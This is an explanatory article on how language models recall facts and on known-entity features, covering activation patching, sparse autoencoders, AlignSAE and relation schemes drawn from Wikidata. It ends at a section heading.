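# Known-entity features in language models and the relation schemes that leave them out

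## How language models recall facts, and how researchers read the process

A known-entity feature is a signal inside a language model that tracks whether the model recognises the person, film or city in its input. Such a signal could help the model decide whether to answer a question or decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan. For Batkin, whose name belongs to no well-known athlete, it correctly declined, apologising for having no record of him. Both questions ask for the same relation, between a person and a sport, so the relation cannot explain why the replies differ.

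Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball). They often study a model's factual knowledge using a relation scheme, a fixed list of relations chosen by people, such as birthplace, employer and director. These schemes leave out recognition, meaning whether the model recognizes an entity, because it is a fact about the model rather than a link between two things in the world. Researchers have found signals for recognition inside several models. By strengthening or weakening these signals, they have made models decline questions they could answer and make up answers to questions they could not. It is less clear exactly what the signals measure, whether models rely on them in ordinary use, and how researchers who start from a fixed list would notice that such a category is missing.

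### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of the models in this research are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Pietro Mennea", for instance, can become Piet, ro, Men and nea. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates for each position and adds them to what is already there:

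$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *i* is the token's position, *ℓ* is the layer, *a* is the update from the layer's attention part, and *m* is the update from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

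Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head computes a "query" at the position that receives information and a "key" at each position that might supply it. When a query and key match well, the head gives the supplying position a large weight and adds a transformed copy of its contents to the receiving position. Information moves only forward through the text. In "Michael Jordan", the token "Jordan" can therefore receive information from "Michael", and the last token of a name is the first position where information from the whole name can be combined.

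An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of this as a memory in which the first matrix holds patterns to match and the second holds what to write when a pattern matches.

### From a name to an answer

Much of the standard account of recall is based on activation patching. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. If copying a single vector restores the correct answer, that vector carried information necessary for the answer.

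In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared three runs of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the clean run, the model received "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the prediction wrong. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored the clean vector at one position in one layer. They measured how much that vector mattered by how far restoring it raised the probability of the right answer above its level in the corrupted run.

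Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP updates at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention updates for only 1.6. The role of this early site was the new finding. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the late layers at the end of the prompt, which were expected because the model produces its answer there.

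Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens between the two sites. Using about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they blocked the final position from attending to chosen words across a band of layers. Blocking attention to the words that express the relation cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45% in earlier layers, and blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60% in later layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation before the subject.

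Language models build up information about a subject before moving it to other token positions, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. They converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included NFL, football and quarterback. In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers cancelled the early MLP updates in GPT-2, that share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention updates.

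The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was, in at least one layer, the top token of the attention update at the final position, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The answer came only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject vector's ranking of words, so attention was selecting one attribute from many rather than just passing along the most prominent one. An attention head that does this is called an attribute-extraction head.

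Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind then took a much narrower case in 2023 and followed it layer by layer: 1,500 athletes, three sports, and one model, Pythia 2.8B. They found that

- attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last token;
- the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert the gathered name into a vector from which the sport is easy to read;
- a handful of later heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the answer position.

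The Google DeepMind team used a linear probe to find where the sport becomes readable. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector. By layer 6, the probe was right about 90% of the time. A probe normally shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The team partly addressed this limitation by building the probe from the weights of head 20. When they replaced everything the model does with the name from layer 16 onward with this probe, accuracy on the task fell only from 100% to 98%.

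The team also gave the model names without questions and could still read the sport with only a small loss of accuracy. Pythia looks up an athlete's sport when it processes the name, even if it hasn't been asked about sport. If a model also registers that it recognises a name, the same token is a natural place to look for that signal, which could be present before the relation appears in the prompt.

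The three-step account describes recall only when it works. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and the Google DeepMind team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport. The account doesn't explain what happens at the last token of "Michael Batkin".

### What later work changed

The foundational studies of 2022 and 2023 used models that are now very old, but their outline of recall has held up fairly well. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which identified known-entity and unknown-entity signals, found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same early and late sites in every language model it tests. It also reports that some models that accept images show only the late site when given a picture of the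 entity instead of its name.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) also supports this timing. Agarwal patched vectors between prompts in four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. For example, when a model was completing a sentence about the capital of France, replacing its final-position vector with one from a prompt about the language of France switched the output to "French" by the middle layers. Using a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan switched the output to "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. Yet patching the country's own token in early layers switched the output 90 to 100% of the time. The model therefore has the entity at the name's position in early layers but moves it to the final position much later. The prompts were short fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the exact layers may not generalize.

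The evidence is weaker for the idea that each fact sits in a particular MLP layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They looked for the earliest layer from which they could freeze the vectors at the entity's tokens and still get the right answer. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the older picture. But when they searched for the layers that the entity's representation had to pass through, they nearly always found several, often with gaps between them. For more than 80% of facts, they also found a different, deeper set of layers that was sufficient, although they could not tell whether the models use these alternatives without intervention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts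 the Same Way?* (2025) also reports differences between models, placing factual associations mainly in early MLPs for GPT-based models but more in attention for Qwen-based ones.

The vector at the last token of an entity's name can change with the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time. It shows in four open models that a year in the prompt alters the subject's last-token vector to suit that year, while a parallel route carries information about the year directly to the answer position.

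The vector for a name's last token does not always contain the full name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a small prompt vector to make a model write out a name from its last-token vector alone. This worked for up to 65% of names in the best models. In Phi-2, the strongest model, the same method recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so models handle names differently from random sequences. How often a name appeared in a large body of training text mattered more for recovery than how many tokens it had. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn to recognise entities through repeated exposure, though a model that can reproduce a name may not know anything about its bearer.

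### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers must choose a property to look for, such as sports, before they can train a probe, but they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing one. SAEs address the problem that single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

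An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent. For an input vector *x*, the encoder computes an activation for each latent, which is how strongly it fires, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

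$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = a(x)W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The *W* terms are learned matrices, and the *b* terms are learned constant offsets. Each row of the decoder matrix is the direction of one latent. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the latent's threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero.

A toy example with three latents shows how the threshold removes a false signal. The input is *x* = (3, 2), and the latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with offsets 0, 0 and −3, every threshold is 1, and the decoder has no offset. Before the threshold, the three values are 3, 2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 3 = 0.4. The 0.4 is a false signal caused by the overlap between directions. The threshold sets it to 0, so the activations are (3, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), which is exactly *x*. Without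 the threshold, the decoder would have returned (3.24, 2.32).

Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, points out that the two terms conflict, because using more latents makes the copy more faithful but harder to read. People name the latents only after training, by reading the texts on which each one fires, and those names are interpretations that can be wrong.

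Much outside research depends on public dictionaries because training them takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Ferrando and colleagues found their entity signals in these SAEs. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

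Researchers can also use a latent's direction to steer the model. They add a multiple of the direction *d* to the residual stream while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*, and see how the output changes. In the toy case, adding the third direction with α = 2 moves *x* from (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6). The third latent now fires at 2.4, as intended, but the first two also rise, from 3 and 2 to 4.2 and 3.6, because the directions overlap. Steering can therefore change more than the target latent, and experimenters usually compare it with adding a vector of equal size in a random direction.

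"Feature" is a broader term than "latent". It covers any internal variable that tracks a property of the input, whether it comes from an SAE, a direction in the residual stream, or a circuit diagram like those Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Base models, chat models and abstention

A base model has learned only to continue text, and a chat model is a base model trained further to answer users as an assistant. The two handle unfamiliar names very differently. When Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku without the chat format and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". This is a reasonable continuation, since a sentence that starts that way nearly always ends with a sport. With the chat format, the same model apologised and declined to answer. Developers deliberately train models to do this. Ferrando and colleagues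 note that, according to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, including data that encourages refusals improved the model's factuality scores.

Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues call it knowledge refusal and detect it by searching replies for stock phrases about missing information or database access. It is different from refusing a harmful request. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has the knowledge to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, but it declines because the two substances together give off a toxic gas. Claude often opens both kinds of reply with "I apologize", so a count of apologies would not distinguish them.

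## What a relation scheme labels and what it leaves out

Whether a model should abstain depends on what it knows about the particular person or thing in the question. But researchers usually sort questions by the relation they ask for, and most of their lists of relations derive from Wikidata, a free, volunteer-edited database hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia.

### Where the relations come from

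Wikidata gives every person, place or concept an item number starting with Q, and every property a number starting with P. Place of birth is P19, occupation is P106 and capital is P36. A statement attaches a property and a value to an item, so Marie Curie's entry can pair "occupation" with "physicist" and again with "chemist". OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) reports 12,783 distinct properties in one copy of the database, so the full list is probably about that size.

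Editors add properties one at a time, after a discussion. *Navigating change* (Roszkowski, 2024) describes this as an institutionalised process with accepted rules and roles. The list therefore reflects what a community of editors has found worth recording about the world.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used relations like these to test language models. Their benchmark, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turns a triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks how highly the model ranks the right word. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the gap correctly. LAMA has four sources:

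- T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text, supplies 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, about 34,000 in all. They include official language, record label and political party.
- Google-RE, a set of facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, supplies place of birth, date of birth and place of death.
- ConceptNet, a database of common sense, supplies 16 relations, such as what a thing is used for or capable of.
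- SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, supplies 305 questions that don't belong to any list of relations.

Petroni and colleagues chose many of these facts because they were easy to score. They kept only single-token answers and dropped two of Google-RE's five relations because most of the answers were longer. They wrote a template by hand for each Google-RE and T-REx relation. They asked only for the object of a triple, never for the relation, partly because people can word a relation in many ways and it's unclear which to count as right. Every model had to choose from the same 21,000 or so words.

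Petroni and colleagues needed a schema to test language models, since they could only grade answers that someone had already written down. They needed it even though they claimed that one advantage of language models over databases is that nobody has to design a schema for them.

LAMA also has no option for declining to answer, so some word always ranks first, even if the subject never appeared in the model's training data. BERT-large, the best model tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of T-REx facts on average. A baseline that always gave the relation's most common answers, regardless of subject, got 22%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has information about the subject.

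According to *BEAR* (2024), a newer benchmark of the same kind, most later researchers narrowed the list further, to the 41 T-REx relations, and all of LAMA's successors take their relations from Wikidata.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) compiled another widely used list, with 47 relations, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Twenty-six are factual, such as a person's mother, a company's CEO and a star's constellation. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata and 20 from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Hernandez and colleagues compiled the rest themselves: eight commonsense relations (a fruit's colour), six linguistic ones (a verb's past tense) and seven that capture social bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation).

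They wanted to know how simply a model gets from a subject to an object. For each relation *r*, they looked for one matrix and one constant vector that would do the job for every subject:

$$R(\mathbf{s}) = W_r\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

Here **s** is the model's vector at the last token of the subject's name, and the map's output should be close to the vector that the model turns into its answer. They estimated the matrix from the model itself by measuring how this answer vector responds to small changes in **s**, averaged over eight examples, and then scaled the matrix up because the raw estimate was too weak. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time.

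A linear map like this returns an output for any vector, including the vector for a name the model has never seen. It has no output that means "no answer". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested 15 of these relations with made-up subjects and found more false answers for the relations that a linear map fits well.

Hernandez and colleagues recorded which facts each model knew. GPT-J got about half of their 11,089 example triples right, and they dropped the other half before running their analysis. They needed this step because they were studying how recall works. But they used the difference between known and unknown facts to clean the data and never treated it as something the model might represent.

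### AlignSAE: a relation scheme as a training target

A relation scheme can also determine what researchers find inside a model. An ordinary SAE isn't trained to give "birth city" its own latent, but *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of relations and trains the SAE to have one latent for each.

Their main experiment uses six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They generated 1,000 fictional people by combining random names with random attributes, and used templates to write five versions of each person's biography. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them. Each relation has four question templates, of which they used two in training and held back two for testing. For birth city, "Where was Grace Wendy Rivera born?" follows a training template, and "What is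 Grace Wendy Rivera's birth city?" follows a test template. All 1,000 people appear in training.

With GPT-2 frozen, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the model answers, and trained an SAE on these vectors. It has 10,000 free latents, which can represent anything, and six slots, one per relation. Training has two phases. For the first 100 epochs, or passes through the data, the SAE learns to copy GPT-2's vectors and the relation labels play no part. (Yang and colleagues include a sparsity penalty in this phase in their main text but not in their appendix.) For the next 500 epochs, it minimises a sum of five terms:

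$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}$$

- The reconstruction and sparsity terms play their usual roles, though the sparsity term penalises the average activation of the free latents and not the number that fire.
- The alignment term converts the six slot activations into probabilities and penalises the SAE when the slot for the relation in the question has a low one.
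- The orthogonality term adds up the squared covariances between slots and free latents, which discourages the free latents from carrying the same information as the slots.
- The value term takes the activation of the correct slot, a single number, and feeds it to a small network that has to predict the first token of the true answer.

The alignment term matters most for what follows. If $z_1, \dots, z_6$ are the slot activations and *r* is the relation in the question, it is

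$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{z_j}}$$

The method worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2's 12. There, the right slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions with new wording. At layer 0, the right slot was the most active for only 23.8% of test questions, not far above the one in six expected by chance.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the slots control the answer. In a swap test, they asked about one relation, steered with the direction of a different slot, and counted a success only if GPT-2 gave the same person's true value for that slot's relation. In one case, GPT-2 answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964", but answered "Wesleyan University" when they turned up the university slot.

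The paper gives a success rate of 94.8% in its abstract but 84.7% in its results tables, where the figure is for layer 6 at a steering strength of 2. The lower figure looks right, because the paper lists 154 failures in its error breakdown and describes the average as covering 1,000 examples. Success depended heavily on steering strength, dropping to 54% at a strength of 1 and 23% at 10.

They also removed the three label-based terms one at a time. Without alignment, slot accuracy fell to chance and 5.3% of swaps succeeded. Without orthogonality, slot accuracy on newly worded questions was still 68.9%, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. Without the value term, slot accuracy again fell almost to chance, which is puzzling because the alignment term was still in place, and swap success reached 72% only at a strength of 100.

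The method was less successful on harder tasks. With 20 relations and questions that chain two of them, such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Avery?", the slots identified both relations perfectly, but only 7.86% of swaps worked, compared with about 1.5 to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. With 91 relations from FB15K, a standard collection of real-world triples, the right slot came first for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of test examples.

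Yang and colleagues write that the one-to-one mapping between slots and relations is "a product of the supervised training objective" and need not reflect how the model organises the information. Their own comparison supports this caution, since an ordinary SAE trained on the same vectors spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents. The swap results are good evidence that GPT-2 has usable information about which relation a question asks for, but they provide no evidence that it divides its knowledge into these six categories or that six categories cover what it represents.

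### Why being known has no slot

The triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) is true whether or not any language model exists. Whether Marie Curie is a known entity depends on which model we ask. Two models can therefore differ on what they know while every triple stays the same, and Hernandez and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They gave three models the same triples and counted correct answers, averaged over 24 runs and rounded here:

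| Relation | Triples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's mother | 994 | 84 | 183 | 614 |
| Person's father | 991 | 109 | 206 | 676 |
| Company's CEO | 298 | 15 | 90 | 156 |
| Superhero's archenemy | 96 | 13 | 22 | 41 |

There must be at least 400 people whose mothers LLaMA-13B can name and GPT-J can't. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because LLaMA-13B's prompt had five worked examples and the other two models' prompts had eight. The counts also measure recall of facts, and a model may well recognise a person without being able to name their mother. The list of triples doesn't show which people a model recognises or which facts it can recall.

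AlignSAE's data has an even clearer example. Yang and colleagues invented the 1,000 people in the biographies, so GPT-2 had no information about them before it was trained on the text. After training, it answered every training question correctly. The table of names, cities and employers was the same before and after.

You could write the missing fact as a triple, such as (Marie Curie, known to, GPT-J). But an annotator could not fill it in by reading about Marie Curie. They would have to test GPT-J, and test it again after any further training. Wikidata records how many Wikipedia editions have an article on someone, but such popularity data is only a stand-in for what a given model recognises.

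Would AlignSAE's training pick up the distinction anyway? Yang and colleagues did not run this experiment, so the answer here is an analysis of their loss. Suppose we ask where two people were born. One is Grace Wendy Rivera, whom GPT-2 learned about in training. The other has a made-up name that appears in no biography. Both questions carry the same label, "birth city". If birth city is the first slot and the slot activations are (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the alignment loss is

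$$-\log\frac{e^5}{e^5+5} = -\log\frac{148.4}{153.4} \approx 0.033$$

The loss is the same for both people, and so is the correction that training makes to the slots, since it depends only on the activations and the label. The SAE does equally well on the alignment term in both cases, although GPT-2 can answer one question and only guess at the other.

The alignment term would penalise the most obvious way of showing the difference. If the birth-city slot fired at only 1 for the stranger, the activations would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the loss would rise to about 1.04, so training would push the slot's activation back up. However, adding the same amount to all six slots leaves the loss unchanged, so (7, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) also gives 0.033. The slots could in principle signal familiarity through their overall level, but doing so would not reduce the alignment term.

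The value term doesn't help either, because it needs the first token of the true answer, and a person who doesn't exist has no true birth city. Anyone who added such people to the training data would have to either leave this term out for them or add the missing category by hand, using an invented target such as "unknown".

The 10,000 free latents could learn to represent familiarity if it varied in the training data, but GPT-2 recognises every person in that data. Suppose it adds the same vector, (2, 0), whenever it recognises a name. Two training vectors might then be (2, 1) and (2, 3). The sparsest way to reproduce the shared part is to set the decoder's constant offset to (2, 0), so that no latent has to fire for it. For a stranger, GPT-2's vector might be (0, 1). If the latents respond as they did to (2, 1), the SAE returns (2, 1). The missing familiarity appears as reconstruction error,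 and no latent represents it. A free latent could still happen to respond differently to strangers, but training does not encourage this.

If the training data did include strangers, a free latent might well learn to track familiarity. The orthogonality term would then push the six slots to be uncorrelated with that latent, so someone looking only at the labelled slots would be even less likely to see familiarity.

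No test in the appendices to *AlignSAE* shows whether any latent responded differently to people the model didn't know. The held-out questions in the main experiment change only the wording, not the people. The same is true of the extra questions that Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write, which they left out of the main experiments because many were too indirect for GPT-2. The FB15K experiment comes closest, with a test set they describe as "unseen templates/persons", but its 75.7% result is only the share of questions for which the right relation slot came first.

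Some of Yang and colleagues' other results fit the idea that a slot tracks the kind of answer and not whether the model has one. When a swap at a strength of 2 failed, the wrong answer still belonged to the right category 75.3% of the time. At a strength of 10, GPT-2 gave Jesse Kian Tate's major as geography when it was physical therapy. They also steered GPT-2 on neutral openings that mention nobody, like "Once upon a time." Turning up the work-city slot made the model begin with "Dallas, TX", and turning up the birth-date slot made it begin with a date.

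One use that Yang and colleagues propose is to look for gaps in a model's knowledge by checking how often the right slot fires for each relation. That check could show that a model confuses employers with work cities, but not which people the model has no information about. Their two-relation experiment also suggests that slot accuracy does not always track knowledge. During GPT-2's training, slot accuracy levelled off early, while accuracy on held-out questions stayed low for many epochs and then jumped.

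### Can't someone just extend the scheme?

If a relation scheme leaves out being known, researchers can add it. People often extend these lists. *Scholarly Wikidata* (2024) proposed two properties that Wikidata lacked for describing academic conferences, the number of submissions and the number of accepted papers, and Wikidata accepted both. Yang and colleagues expanded AlignSAE from six slots to 91 with the same design, and they point out that slots could stand for concepts other than relations.

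This is right as far as it goes, and nothing about the method prevents a slot for known entities. But it would take more than another row in the list. The six relation slots compete, because each question asks for exactly one relation. Being known doesn't compete with birth city, since a question can be about a birth city and about a known person. Suppose we add a seventh slot to the same alignment term and it fires at 5 for Grace Wendy Rivera, alongside the birth-city slot. The loss becomes

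$$-\log\frac{e^5}{2e^5+5} \approx 0.71$$

The loss is only about 0.04 when the new seventh slot is inactive, so training would turn it off for the very people it should fire for. The slot would need a separate yes-or-no loss and training questions about people GPT-2 doesn't know, with each person labeled as known or unknown to GPT-2.

Labels for known entities are harder to get than labels for relations. A person can mark "Where was she born?" as a birth-city question once, and the label applies to every model. To label known entities, researchers have to question each model separately, decide how many correct answers are enough, and allow for lucky guesses like those that gave LAMA's baseline its 22%.

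Someone also has to think of the category. *Scholarly Wikidata* found its gaps by comparing Wikidata with other people's lists of conference terms, which works when one list has something that another lacks. The format can hold fairly unusual relations, since Yang and colleagues had slots for "has crush on" and "owes debt to" in the two-relation experiment. But comparing lists of facts about the world is unlikely to turn up a property that belongs to a model and an entity together. Researchers need to look inside models to find categories of this kind.

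## Finding the features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities into known and unknown by how much Gemma 2 could answer about them, then searched a public dictionary of SAE latents for ones that fire much more on one group than on the other. They published their code, and the search requires no new training, so anyone with a dictionary for another model can repeat it.

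### Sorting entities by what the model can answer

They took four types of entity from Wikidata, along with some of the attributes that Wikidata lists for each type:

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
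| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues turned each attribute into a sentence for the model to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" for films and "The place of birth of the player Michael Jordan is" for players. They ran these prompts on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the answers with Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences such as spelling variations.

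Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For example, a film is known if Gemma 2 2B correctly names its director and genre, but it is discarded if the model gets only the genre right. The same film can be known for the 9B model and unknown for the 2B model.

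This procedure uses a relation scheme to define a category that the scheme doesn't contain. If *R* is the list of relations for an entity's type, the label depends on a count:

$$K(e) = \sum_{r \in R} \mathbb{1}[\text{the model answers } r \text{ correctly for } e]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The entity is known if *K* is 2 or more and unknown if *K* is 0. Adding up the answers over several relations gives a usable label, even though none of the relations in the table means "known". A slot for known entities in AlignSAE would have needed this kind of label. Ferrando and colleagues produced it automatically from a pool of almost 35,000 entities.

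The choice of relations affects which entities count as known. A model might recite a song's lyrics but fail to give its artist, album, year or genre, and the song would then count as unknown.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error, in which a model knows an entity but fails on the attributes they chose, and the opposite error, in which a model correctly guesses attributes of an entity it doesn't know. They wanted a reasonable division between the groups and did not aim for perfect labels.

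Lucky guesses can lead the rule to label an unknown entity as known. Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows nothing about a film but has an independent 10% chance of guessing each of its six attributes. It will get all six wrong 53% of the time, and the film will be correctly labeled unknown. It will get exactly one right 35% of the time, and the film will be dropped. In the remaining 11% of cases, it will get two or more right, and the film will be wrongly labeled known. For a player, who has only three attributes, the chance of this error is about 3%.

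The opposite error is more common for players than for films. If a model has a 50% chance of recalling each attribute of an entity it knows, it will miss all three attributes for one player in eight, but all six for only one film in 64. Real chances vary a lot between attributes. For example, a song's genre is far easier to guess than a film's screenwriter.

Discarding the middle group therefore removes many lucky guesses. It also limits the search to fairly clear cases, so an entity about which the model can recall exactly one fact does not affect which latents are selected.

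Ferrando and colleagues then split the labelled entities at random into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets, and searched for latents using the training set.

### Scoring every latent

For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, such as "Men" in "12 Angry Men". They chose this position because of the earlier studies of recall. The relation comes later in these prompts, so a latent that fires at "Men" is responding only to the title and the words before it.

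The dictionary was Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the whole collection at more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Ferrando and colleagues used one SAE per layer, at the default sparsity on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. For every latent, they computed a separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$$

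Here *ℓ* is the layer, *j* is the latent, and the two *f* terms are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the latent fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. The score ignores how strongly the latent fires. A latent that fires on 70% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.6. The score for detecting unknown entities has the opposite sign, so this latent would score −0.6 there. A perfect detector would score 1.

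Random labelling errors lower these scores. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, a latent that tracks knowledge perfectly will score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. High scores are fairly unlikely to arise by chance, even with so many latents to choose from. If each group had 1,000 entities and a latent fired on half of them at random, its score would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, and the highest score among a million such latents would be only about 0.11.

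Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose a model can guess a city's country, and perhaps its rough elevation, when the name looks Swiss. Some cities with Swiss-looking names would then end up in the known group even if the model had no information about them, which would inflate the score of a latent that responds to Swiss-looking names.

A latent like that is unlikely to do well on songs, which is one reason to test each latent on several types. Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separate score for each of the four types, kept the lowest, and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest:

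$$\text{known-entity latent} = \underset{\ell,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},t}_{\ell,j}$$

Here *t* ranges over players, films, cities and songs, and the search covers every latent in every layer. They chose the unknown-entity latent the same way, using the scores for unknown entities.

Here is how the rule would treat two latents with invented scores:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
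|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Latent A is excellent on three types and has the higher average. But on songs it might fire on 8% of the known ones and 3% of the unknown ones, a difference of 0.05, which is nearly useless. Latent B is only fair on all four types, but it ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.40. Latent A would still be better for detecting unfamiliar basketball players. Ferrando and colleagues wanted a latent for recognition in general, though, and A's failure on songs suggests that it tracks something narrower.

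The rule selects latents that work across entity types, so it is not very impressive that the selected latents work on all four. The search could still have failed, though, if every latent had done badly on at least one type.

Before making their final choice, Ferrando and colleagues excluded any latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They needed this step because the separation score compares names only with other names, so it doesn't show whether a latent also fires throughout ordinary text. A latent for common English words, for example, might fire on the last word of many famous film titles and less often on the last piece of an obscure surname, so it could get a decent score without having much to do with entities. The two latents they chose in Gemma 2 2B fire on about 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens in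 FineWeb, a collection of web text.

### Which latents won, and what they fire on

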